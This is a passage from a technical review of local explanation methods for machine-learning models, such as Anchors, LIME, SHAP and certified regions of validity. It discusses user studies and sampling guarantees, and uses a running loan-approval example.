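The rule "if x1 ≥ 0.49, approve" is almost right for the loan model, and whether it passes depends on the kind of check. It cannot be proved, because an applicant at (0.49, 0.4) satisfies it but scores only 0.49. It would pass a sampled test with a 95% precision threshold, since its precision is 99%. A check against 100 past applicants who satisfy the rule has about a 37% chance of finding no exception, so the result depends on who happened to apply.

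Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, tested how often rules from the weaker checks fail the strictest one. They held each rule's conditions fixed and searched all combinations of the other feature values for an input with a different output. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, they found exceptions to 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method and about 87% of the rules from Anchors.

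Those failure rates are less serious than they sound. Neither method promises a rule without exceptions over all inputs, and a single exception counts as a failure even if no real person has that combination of features. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) deals with impossible inputs by adding background constraints, for instance that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000. A proof then only has to cover inputs that satisfy the constraints, but someone has to know them and write them down.

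Searching for exceptions is also weaker than proving that there are none, because a search that tries only some of the possible inputs can miss an exception. One dataset that Geng and colleagues used has 34 features, and a typical rule fixes about 10 of them. If each of the other 24 had ten possible values, a complete check would take 10²⁴ queries.

### Why a rule has no weights

A rule's surrogate is a constant, so it has no slopes to report as weights for income or savings. The rule's conditions also have no weights, because each one is either in the rule or not. Hyperbox descriptors are slightly looser because they allow the prediction to vary within a set range, but they don't describe how it varies.

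A feature that isn't in the rule may still matter a great deal. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.9), savings contribute 0.8 of the score of 1.7, but the rule "if x1 ≥ 0.5, approve" doesn't include them. Geng and colleagues give a made-up example in which an insurer refuses a man life insurance. SHAP assigns 35% to his age, 20% to his blood pressure and 10% to his smoking. The rule is that the insurer refuses everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140, so it leaves out age, the feature with the largest SHAP score.

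The Anchors search produces some numbers that resemble weights. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the condition on x1 raised the precision by 31 percentage points, and the condition on x2 lowered it by 19. Anchors uses these figures to choose a rule and then discards them. They would be hard to interpret anyway, because a condition's effect depends on which others are already in the rule. Formal feature attribution gets weights by counting how often each feature appears across many abductive explanations.

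Interval widths look like a more promising substitute, since a model that reacts strongly to a feature should leave it little room to move. Suppose the score is 3·x1 + x2 and has to stay within 0.3 of the instance's score. If x1 can move by d1 in either direction and x2 by d2, the box is valid as long as

3·d1 + d2 ≤ 0.3

The largest such box has d1 = 0.05 and d2 = 0.15. The feature with three times the weight has a third of the other's width, so here the widths reflect the model's sensitivity.

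But a box with d1 = 0.09 and d2 = 0.03 is also maximal, and it makes x2 look like the more sensitive feature. An algorithm that widens one feature at a time, like that of Izza and colleagues, could use up the whole margin on the first, returning d1 = 0.1 and d2 = 0 if it began with x1, or d1 = 0 and d2 = 0.3 if it began with x2. Widths also don't show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the score. All of these boxes would be the same if the score were 3·x1 − x2, where raising x2 lowers the score.

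The box also depends on the chosen range of scores. For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the largest box in which the lender approves everyone lets savings take any value, which makes them look irrelevant. If the score must stay within 0.1 of the applicant's, the largest box limits x1 to between 0.5 and 0.7 and savings to at most 0.5, and its coverage is only 10%. Neither box shows that savings have no effect on the score up to 0.5 and count double above it.

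### Anchors that contradict each other

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors, they left open how to find conflicting rules. Siala and colleagues studied this by rerunning the original experiments with the same three datasets, four model types, and settings. The models predicted whether a released prisoner would reoffend, whether a Lending Club loan would go bad, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for every instance in each validation set. For each pair of rules with opposite predictions, they used a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfied both.

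They found such conflicts in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the share of opposite-prediction pairs that overlap.

| Model | Recidivism | Lending | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |

The percentages refer to pairs of rules, not people. Some pairs may overlap only at combinations of values that no applicant has, and the experiment did not measure how many people satisfy two conflicting rules. The number of overlapping pairs also varies widely. The 9.38% for logistic regression on the lending data comes from 54 pairs among only 50 rules, while the neural network on the income data had 3,212.

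Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts. Their results for recidivism and income fit this, with random forests the most accurate and logistic regression the least. In the lending results, however, logistic regression had by far the most overlap despite nearly the highest test accuracy (83.5%), and the neural network had the least overlap despite the lowest accuracy (82.5%).

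Rules can conflict even when each meets its precision threshold. In the loan example, "if x1 ≥ 0.45, approve" has a precision of 95.3%, and "if x1 ≤ 0.52 and x2 ≤ 0.5, refuse" has a precision of 96.2%. Both meet a 95% threshold, but about 3.5% of all applicants satisfy the conditions of both. The lender refuses one such applicant, at (0.48, 0.3), who could fairly cite the first rule and ask why.

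The threshold limits how large such an overlap can be. The model gives each input only one output, so wherever two opposite rules overlap, one of them is wrong. If both have a precision of at least 95% under the same distribution, the overlap can be at most 5% of the sum of their coverages. The two loan rules cover 55% and 26% of applicants, so their overlap can be at most about 4% of all applicants. This limit doesn't apply if Anchors uses a different perturbation distribution for each instance, which it can do.

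A rule with 95% precision describes what usually happens in its region, so someone who satisfies it can't treat it as a guarantee. The exceptions are also unlikely to be spread evenly. In the loan example they all lie near the approval boundary, where applicants have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Rules without exceptions can't give opposite predictions for the same case if their evidence covers that case. The evidence for summary-explanations covers only past cases, so two with opposite predictions can still both apply to the next applicant. For proved rules, it covers every input included in the proofs.

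## What does a reader lose when the weights or the region are missing?

A reader who has feature weights but no region has to guess which other inputs the weights apply to, and a reader who has a rule but no weights has to guess how much each condition matters. Neither gap would matter much if the explanation still narrowed down what the model does on other inputs. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out when an explanation does this.

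### How many models fit the same explanation

Suppose a reader knows that the model belongs to some set of functions, such as all linear functions or all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The reader can use the model's output for the explained instance to rule out every function that gives a different output there. The reader can then use the explanation to rule out every function that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if this second step makes the remaining set less complex, not merely smaller.

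Their measure is *Rademacher complexity*. To compute it, one draws n random inputs, gives each a random label of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity of the set is the average quality of this best match over many draws. If the set can match almost any labels, a reader learns very little about the model's outputs from knowing that the model is in the set.

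The complexity of the set of functions that fit an explanation is a better test than the set's size, because ruling out a few odd functions is easy. A decision tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the splits, so learning that the gradient is zero at the explained instance rules out only the trees that split exactly there. The remaining trees can match random labels as well as before, so the set's complexity has not fallen.

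For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.6 and the gradient is (1, 0). These numbers would determine the lender's model completely if the reader knew it was linear, but they determine almost nothing if the reader knows only that it is differentiable. A differentiable function can have this score and gradient at the applicant and any outputs at a thousand other points. Even if the reader knows that the model stays very close to some linear function, the gradient reveals little about that function, because a ripple too small to matter can have any slope.

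With continuous features, the SHAP values for one instance depend only on the model's average output across the population and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the instance. A random applicant almost never has an income of exactly 0.6 or savings of exactly 0.4. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each of a thousand random applicants in a separate tiny leaf and give each leaf any output without changing the instance's SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for such trees. They prove the same for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such additive models.

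Anchors fail too, even though they state a region. The rule "if x1 ≥ 0.4, approve" has a precision of about 91%, so the model refuses about 9% of the applicants the rule covers, and they could be anywhere in the region. For any thousand applicants in the region, a deep enough tree can reproduce any pattern of approvals and refusals and still approve 91% of the region as a whole. The exception is a rule with a precision of exactly 100%, which is informative for trees of any depth because it excludes every tree that gives the opposite label to more than a negligible share of the region. Sampling cannot establish a precision of 100%, so in practice this exception applies only to proved rules.

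### Two remedies

One remedy is a known limit on the model's complexity. Gradients become informative if the reader knows how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change, but a limit on steepness alone isn't enough. SHAP values and imperfect anchors become informative if the reader knows the tree's maximum depth.

The other remedy is to add a radius r and a number δ to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call the result a *locally stable* explanation if the explanations of any two inputs within r of the instance differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. For gradients, δ acts as a limit on curvature within that region, so the tangent's error at a distance d from the instance, up to r, is at most ½δd². A reader then has weights, a region and an error bound. The proof still assumes a known limit on how steep the model can be.

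The loan model shows why the second remedy can work where the first doesn't. Its slope in x2 jumps from 0 to 2 at the midpoint, so no limit on curvature holds for the whole model. Within 0.1 of the applicant, however, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The lender could report the gradient with r = 0.1 and an arbitrarily small δ, because the surrogate g = x1 would be exact throughout the ball. The reader would have to trust the lender or find a way to check, which is difficult from outside.

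### What the theorems mean for ordinary models

Günther and colleagues conclude that without one of these additions, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for auditing or for satisfying the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

That conclusion goes further than the proofs. The complexity calculation picks the best function after drawing the inputs and labels, so it can place a rule's exceptions exactly where they do most harm. By contrast, a lender's model is fixed before the next applicant arrives. If the applicant satisfies a rule with 95% precision and comes from the distribution used to calculate that precision, the rule's prediction has a 95% chance of being right, however deep the tree. SHAP values also reveal something about any model, because a reader who has them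 and the score can work out the average score. Without further assumptions, though, the reader can't deduce the output for any applicant other than the one explained.

The positive results are also weaker than they sound, because any drop in complexity counts, however small. A single tree that copied a model adding up 400 trees, each with three levels of splits, might need as many as 1,200 levels. Because that limits the depth, SHAP values are informative in the formal sense, but the drop in complexity could be far too small to help anyone. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation gives, and that nobody yet knows which limits on curvature are tight enough to be useful.

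Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments on trained models give a better idea of the practical loss. They simulated users who applied the explanation of one instance to others in a test set. The models were logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a neural network, each trained on the income, recidivism and Lending Club data. Anchors, applied wherever their conditions held, had an average precision between 93.4% and 99.7%, so they met the 95% threshold or fell slightly short of it. LIME's surrogates, applied to every test input regardless of distance, were right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time.

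A second simulated user applied LIME only when the surrogate's predicted probability was above a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues used the test answers to set the threshold so that LIME's precision matched that of anchors. LIME then covered about twice as many inputs as anchors on the income data (17% to 22%, against 8% to 11%), but less than half as many on the lending data. So weights with a well-chosen threshold can compete with rules, but a real user could not choose it this way, and the right threshold varied from 67% to 91%. A threshold based on distance from the instance, which might seem the natural way to picture LIME's region, always did worse.

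*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained software agents to predict a model's outputs. With 16 training examples, the agents reached 82.3% accuracy from the data alone, 89.2% with anchors and 94.2% with LIME. This is another simulation, but it is less useful here because each agent received the explanation for the input whose output it had to predict. The agent may therefore have inferred part of the answer from that input's weights, which is a different task from using one applicant's weights to predict another's outcome.

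### People predicting with weights and with rules

The 2018 paper on Anchors also includes a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and recidivism data, each student first looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. After each round, they predicted the model's output for ten random test inputs. They were to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. In the table, "answered" is the share of inputs for which students made a prediction, and "precision" is the share of those predictions that were right.

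| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: precision | Recidivism: answered | Recidivism: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

After seeing one explanation on the income data, students with LIME confidently gave a wrong answer for roughly 28% of the inputs, while students with an anchor never did. One would expect this loss when weights come without a region, because people apply the weights where they don't hold. Students with an anchor were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. But they left more than half of the inputs unanswered and got 43% of all the inputs right, compared with roughly 61% for students with LIME.

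The results in the other rows are less consistent. With two explanations on the income data, precision was slightly higher with LIME than with anchors. On recidivism, a second LIME explanation made students more willing to answer but much less accurate. The samples are small. About 13 students made ten predictions each in every LIME and anchor cell, so the 97.8% precision with one anchor on recidivism is based on about 32 answers. On a third task, predicting a model's answers to questions about two images, precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME.

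Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and found clear evidence that LIME helped with tabular data but none that anchors did. Average accuracy was 81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with anchors and 70.7% with no explanation, each with a margin of seven to nine points. The choice of measure may partly explain the disagreement, since a reader can improve precision, but not plain accuracy, by making no prediction outside a rule's region. Which result matters more depends on whether the reader can say "I don't know".

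Weights that don't come from a surrogate may be even harder to apply to new inputs. In the experiments in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people predicted a model's decisions better with LIME than with SHAP. This fits the earlier point that SHAP values for one instance don't include a function that could make a prediction for a neighbour.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

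In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how often people notice a gap in an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain exactly, so a poor surrogate model could not have caused any misreading.

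For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, without plus or minus signs. A participant might have to judge whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show the direction of any effect, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

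For feature importance, 68% of people judged the settled statement correctly. Based on Xuan and colleagues' regression results, about 20% judged the unsettled statement correctly, which is worse than random guessing among three answers. The best result on unsettled statements was 39%, for counterfactuals. People who misjudged the unsettled statement about feature importance were also more confident than those who got it right.

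Participants rated feature importance and a plot of the model's decision boundary as the easiest explanations to understand, but they also most often read more into these two than the explanations showed. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that clarity itself encourages misreading. The evidence is thin, because there were only four kinds of explanation and each kind left different statements unsettled. Some of those statements may have been more tempting to accept than others.

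### Telling people what an explanation can answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, went on to study how these misreadings arise and whether a warning prevents them. They use "scope" to mean the set of questions an explanation can answer, not the region of inputs where it holds. The two meanings overlap in one question their participants faced, which was whether a finding about one applicant also applied to others.

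The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network with six features scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if the feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations could answer all four questions.

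Participants generally read what they were shown correctly. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made assumptions to reach one. Four of the nine took a negative SHAP value as evidence that the applicant should increase that feature, a mistake Molnar warns against. All nine inferred feature importance from the steepness or shape of the curves. All nine also assumed that the trends for this applicant would hold for other applicants, a mistake that a stated region of validity is supposed to prevent.

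The interviewers then put all three explanations on one screen, so that participants could find the answer to every question in at least one of them. This didn't reliably correct the misreadings, because people tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and either used the others to confirm what they already believed or ignored them. One participant, who had wrongly inferred a ranking of features from the curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP values and took the agreement as proof that the curves were a good source. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't fix this either, because it never pointed out why the question couldn't be answered from the first explanation.

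Xuan and colleagues designed the online experiment around this failure. Its 316 participants saw either SHAP values or the curves, and were split into three groups. One group got only a brief note on what the explanation shows. The second could question a chatbot that told them when the explanation lacked the information to answer a question, and why. The third group's chatbot did the same, then showed a complementary explanation that could answer it. Each person in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation didn't contain the answers to six of these questions, and the table gives the share of those six that participants recognised as unanswerable.

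| Explanation | Brief note only | Scope disclosed | Scope disclosed and complementary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Disclosing the scope added 21 percentage points for SHAP values and about 18 for the curves. The complementary explanation added another 16 and 26, respectively. All of these differences were statistically significant. People also got better at the questions the explanation could answer, which suggests that the chatbot had not merely trained them to answer "cannot tell" more often. For SHAP values, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 79.2% with disclosure and 80.4% with both.

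Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. The online experiment also had no group that saw a complementary explanation without the disclosure, so the evidence that such an explanation doesn't work without it comes only from the nine interviews.

Participants who learned only which questions the SHAP values couldn't be used to answer rated the values as less detailed than participants with the brief note did. Adding the complementary explanation removed this difference.

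These results don't test a region of validity directly, because the accuracy figures pool the question about other applicants with the other unanswerable questions. But they suggest that many readers would make the same mistakes even if a line of text under the weights gave the range in which they hold. People who got disclosure alone missed half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and two-thirds of those about the curves, even with a chatbot explaining the limits in response to their questions.

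### What a rule leaves out

The lender refuses a different loan applicant, at (0.2, 0.3). The largest box of refusals around this applicant gives the rule "if x1 < 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, refuse". Both conditions look equally important, and the applicant might hope to get approved by raising savings (x2) just past the midpoint, to 0.51. The score would then be 0.22, still far below the 0.5 needed for approval. The rule guarantees refusal inside the box but doesn't describe what happens outside it. The gradient, (1, 0), shows that a small rise in savings leaves the score unchanged and that x1 raises it one for one. It doesn't show that savings start to count past the midpoint, or that raising them to 0.65 would be enough for approval.

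Rules are least helpful close to a decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model predicts with a probability of only 57% that a married man with a blue-collar job earns more than $50,000. The data has 12 features, and his anchor has nine conditions, including his age, race, sex, education and occupation. Hardly anyone else satisfies it, and he can learn little from it except that he is near the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME's weights may be preferable in such cases, although people may still apply them too widely.

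In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants found rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that rules were hard to understand because the "reasoning" behind them was missing. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. A rule's precision measures how consistently the model gives an output, so a rule can have high precision even when the model is wrong.

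*FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) shows both the weights and the region, because a rule's conditions don't rank the features. It lists the features in order of their SHAP values. Beside each one, it shows how the feature is distributed in the data, where the instance falls, and, if the rule has a condition on that feature, the range of values the condition allows.

The feature weights and the region can disagree. In one example, a model classifies a loan applicant as a bad risk. The two features with the largest SHAP values are the status of the applicant's checking account and the applicant's housing, but the display shows rule conditions only for employment, the purpose of the loan and age. The raw text of the rule also has conditions on checking account status and housing, but in negative form, such as that the applicant doesn't own a home. So part of the disagreement comes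 from how the display simplifies the rule. A reader who saw only the display could easily conclude that the rule doesn't use the two most important features.

Cappuccio and colleagues tested the combined display on 15 master's students in data science, against two displays that showed the rule alone. For three loan applicants, the students had to name the features in the rule, any conditions that didn't matter to the prediction, and the condition that mattered most. They made fewer errors with the combined display but took longer, and ten of the 15 preferred it. However, answering the last two questions requires a ranking, which a rule alone doesn't contain. The test shows that people can find weights shown on the screen, but the students didn't have to predict the model's output for a new input or say where the weights stop applying.

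In their tests of prediction, Hase and Bansal included a display that combined explanations from several methods, but they found no clear evidence that it helped. The parts came from separate methods, and readers had to work out how they fitted together, as they did with the screen showing three explanations in the 2026 interviews.

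## Can a region be added to an existing attribution?

Someone who already has a linear explanation can find out where it applies without replacing it. They keep the surrogate fixed, compare it with the black-box model on new inputs, and search for the largest region in which the two agree. In the loan example, this means taking g = x1 from the gradient and locating the boundary at x2 = 0.55 using only queries to the model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of statistical methods that adapt to context, recommends describing the region where a local surrogate is valid and reporting how well it fits there. Two methods from 2024 do this for explanations from other methods.

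### Growing a box one feature at a time

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, begin with a test for single inputs. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the surrogate g counts as faithful to the model f at an input x if

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

They then look for a box around the instance. The box's *purity* is the share of its volume in which the surrogate is faithful. The best box is the largest one that contains the instance and reaches a chosen purity, such as 99%. Measuring volume doesn't require knowing how real inputs are distributed, but every feature needs a minimum and a maximum. Otherwise, a feature that makes no difference would give the box infinite volume.

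Sampling points throughout the input space and picking the largest box that contains no unfaithful ones works poorly when there are many features. The samples leave huge gaps, so the box covers space that nobody has checked. Havasi and colleagues report that such boxes almost always have a purity near zero.

Their algorithm divides the problem instead. It first finds an interval for each feature with the others held at the instance's values. For the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4) and a tolerance of 0.1, x1 can take any value and x2 can go from 0 to 0.55. The algorithm then lets both features vary at once, but searches only inside those two intervals. With more features, it keeps merging groups this way, one feature at a time, so that the search space never grows much faster than the box.

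At each merge, the algorithm samples points and labels them faithful or unfaithful. It then uses an existing search method to find a box around the instance that contains many faithful points and no unfaithful ones. It tests the box by drawing fresh points from it. If any are unfaithful, the algorithm adds those to the list of points to avoid and searches again.

This shortcut assumes that the best box for a set of features lies inside the best box for any smaller set, which is not always true. The largest box for income and savings might be wide and flat, while the largest box for income, savings and debts might have a tall, narrow cross-section. The algorithm would then return a box that still passes the test but is smaller than necessary.

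### What 459 samples can establish

Suppose a box's purity is below 99%. Each random point from it then has less than a 99% chance of being faithful, and the chance that n points in a row are all faithful is below 0.99ⁿ. To keep this chance to at most 1%, the test needs

n ≥ log 0.01 / log 0.99 ≈ 458.2

so 459 faithful points out of 459 support a purity of at least 99% with 99% confidence. The number of features doesn't come into the formula. Checking a given box takes 459 samples whether the model has two features or 200.

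But a search tests many boxes, and each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. Havasi and colleagues therefore divide the 1% risk among all the tests, giving each successive test a smaller share. By their formula, the first test needs about 507 samples and the hundredth about 1,340.

One unfaithful point in the sample is enough to fail a box, so most boxes that pass are much purer than required. A box with 99.9% purity would pass a 459-sample test only 63% of the time, and one with 99.99% purity would pass 96% of the time. Havasi and colleagues measured a typical purity of about 99.99% when they had asked for 99%. Because the test is so strict, the user gets a smaller box.

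Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the same all-must-pass formula for a different purpose. They take the features that an attribution method selected as important, add a few others at random, and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. They also estimate how often it does, which allows for some failures but requires far more samples. By their formula, an estimate within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples, compared with 459 for the all-must-pass test. Their certificate covers additions to a set of features, so it doesn't give a region of inputs.

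The 99% in a box's certificate is a share of the box's volume, not of the applicants in it. If the loan applicant's box extended to x2 = 0.555, its purity would be 99.1%. But if every applicant in the box happened to have savings between 0.551 and 0.555, the surrogate's error would exceed the tolerance for all of them. Drawing the test points from the population of applicants would fix this, but the certificate would then apply only to that population. Purity also does not limit how large the errors can be in the remaining 1%.

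### Why nobody can promise the largest box

Finding the largest box is much harder than checking one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as "D choose D/2", the number of ways to pick half of D features. This number is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20, and about 155 million for 30.

The proof uses an example in which the surrogate is faithful in a small pocket that is hard to find. Suppose there are 20 features that range from 0 to 1, and the surrogate is faithful wherever at most nine of them are above 0.5. It is also faithful in one pocket where ten particular features are above 0.5 and the other ten are not. An algorithm that finds this pocket can return a box twice as large as an algorithm that doesn't find it. But the pocket could be in any of 184,756 places, each query can check only one of them, and queries elsewhere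 don't help locate it, so the search takes about 92,000 queries on average.

Few real models are likely to have faithful regions that are this hard to find. The theorem rules out an algorithm that always finds the largest box efficiently, but not one that usually finds a large box. The proof also requires a purity of exactly 100%. Havasi and colleagues say that lower purities are at least as difficult, but this version of the example doesn't show that. The pocket fills only about 0.1% of the larger box, so a user who accepts 99% purity could include the pocket without knowing whether the surrogate is faithful there.

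Havasi and colleagues tested their algorithm on an artificial problem with ten features, where they could calculate the largest box without exceptions. The algorithm found boxes of about that size or slightly larger, because its test can miss rare exceptions. Depending on the settings, a typical search took from about 2 seconds to a minute with ten features, and from 15 seconds to ten minutes with 30.

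### How large the boxes are

Havasi and colleagues tested their boxes on five tabular datasets, with random forests as the black-box models. They compared the boxes with two simpler regions, a ball around the instance and a box grown greedily, one side at a time. The table converts the average log-volumes for linear surrogates into the side of a cube with the same volume, measured in standard deviations of the features.

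| Dataset | Features | Ball | Greedy box | Divide-and-conquer box | Queries for divide-and-conquer box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 52,000 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 75,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 70,000 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 245,000 |

On the diabetes data, the divide-and-conquer box has about 20,000 times the volume of the greedy one, although its sides are less than three times as long. The greedy search also used more queries on every dataset, up to 1.7 million on the cancer data.

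These boxes are less useful to someone reading the weights than their size suggests. In this comparison, Havasi and colleagues counted the surrogate as faithful if it predicted the same class as the model. As in the loan example, a surrogate can do that even where its scores are badly wrong, so a box can extend well beyond the area where the weights are accurate.

A large box may still contain few real inputs, so Havasi and colleagues also generated data in five clusters and measured how much of the instance's cluster each region captured. With ten features, a random forest as the black box and a linear surrogate, the divide-and-conquer box captured 53% of the cluster, the greedy box 14% and the ball 0.5%. With a neural network as the black box, the divide-and-conquer box captured 32%, still far more than the other two.

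### A short side can expose a misleading weight

If a surrogate gives a feature no weight, the box should be long in that direction. The loan surrogate gives savings no weight, but its box ends at x2 = 0.55, just over halfway up the scale. A reader can therefore see that savings matter somewhere, even though the gradient at the applicant's position is correctly zero.

Havasi and colleagues tested this idea on all five datasets. For each dataset, they picked an important feature and built a linear surrogate that ignored it. They then computed boxes for that surrogate against two models, one that also ignored the feature and one that used it. The boxes were clearly shorter along that feature when the model used it.

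The test was easier than it would be in practice, because Havasi and colleagues left out instances where the misleading surrogate stayed faithful over more than 30% of the feature's range. They also kept only instances where the model's confidence was at most 80%, which are closer to the decision boundary. So the experiment shows that the search can detect a failure that is known to be there, but not how often a misleading weight would produce a short side.

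A short side doesn't prove that a weight is misleading either. On the Boston data, one box had a short side for a feature the model ignored, because the search had missed a larger box. A long side is stronger evidence, since the box has passed the sampling test.

### Growing a cube around the instance

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for a simpler shape with a stricter condition. Their method, Ecertify, searches for the largest cube centred on the instance in which every point meets a fidelity threshold θ:

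1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ

A threshold of 0.9 is the same as a tolerance of 0.1. The cube's only size parameter is its half-width w, the distance from the instance to each side. For the loan applicant, the largest w is 0.15, because the cube then reaches x2 = 0.55.

The search doubles the cube's half-width until a cube fails, then cuts it back. Suppose a half-width of 0.1 passes and the search tries 0.2. It finds a violation at (0.65, 0.58), which is 0.05 from the applicant in x1 and 0.18 in x2. Its new upper limit is the smallest of these distances that is larger than the last successful half-width, which is 0.18. It then tries the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.18, which is 0.14. If that passes, it tries 0.16, and so on. Each time, it queries only the space outside the last cube that passed.

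Dhurandhar and colleagues propose three ways to allocate the queries. Uniform sampling spreads them evenly over the space. The incremental version draws some centres at random and samples around each one, then repeats this with twice as many centres and half as many samples per centre. The adaptive version also samples around random centres, but it repeatedly drops the half with the best fidelity and uses the remaining queries on the others, where violations are more likely.

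For uniform sampling, the guarantee comes from a short calculation. If violations fill a share F of the region, one random query misses them with a probability of 1 − F, and Q queries all miss them with a probability of (1 − F)^Q. This is at most exp(−QF), so the chance of finding a violation is at least

1 − exp(−QF)

With 1,000 queries, the search has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing violations that fill 1% of the region, but about a 90% chance of missing violations that fill only 0.01%. Dhurandhar and colleagues state the bound slightly more generally, with F as the share of points whose fidelity is within a small margin of the worst in the cube.

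The user doesn't know F, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities of the sampled points. If the samples missed a small pocket of violations, the estimate will miss it too. They also give a bound from extreme value theory, which uses the gap between the two worst fidelities in the sample. In a test with 10,000 features and 1,000 uniform queries, the first approach gave a probability of 1.000 or just below that the search had come close to the worst fidelity, while the second gave only 0.05. Both are lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other, but a user would draw very different conclusions from them.

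If a limit on the model's steepness is known, a region can be computed without querying the model. When the surrogate matches the model at the instance, its error at distance r is at most r times the sum of the model's maximum steepness and the length of the surrogate's weight vector. For the loan model, these are about 2.24 and 1, so the error stays within 0.1 up to a distance of 0.031. The bound holds at every point in this region, but the region extends only about a fifth of the way to the real boundary.

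### How accurate and fast the cubes are

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested Ecertify on a function whose correct answer they knew. Near the instance, the function is the sum of all the features, and the surrogate gives each feature a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. At a threshold of 0.75, the correct half-width is 1 divided by the number of features, or 0.0001 for 10,000 features. With 10,000 queries per cube, the three strategies returned between 0.000089 and 0.000094. Uniform sampling took 5 seconds, adaptive sampling 88 seconds and incremental sampling 113 seconds. An existing optimisation toolbox that they adapted to the same task took 73 minutes.

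These results depend heavily on how the search shrinks the cube. With 1,000 features, the correct half-width is 0.001. In a cube ten times too wide, violations occur only where the features' deviations add up to more than 1, which is true of fewer than one random point in 20 million. Even 10,000 uniform queries would almost certainly find no violation in this cube. The search avoids accepting it because an earlier violation, found in a much larger cube, nearly always has at least one very small coordinate, and the search sets its upper limit to the smallest coordinate it can use. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the mean or the largest coordinate instead, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions.

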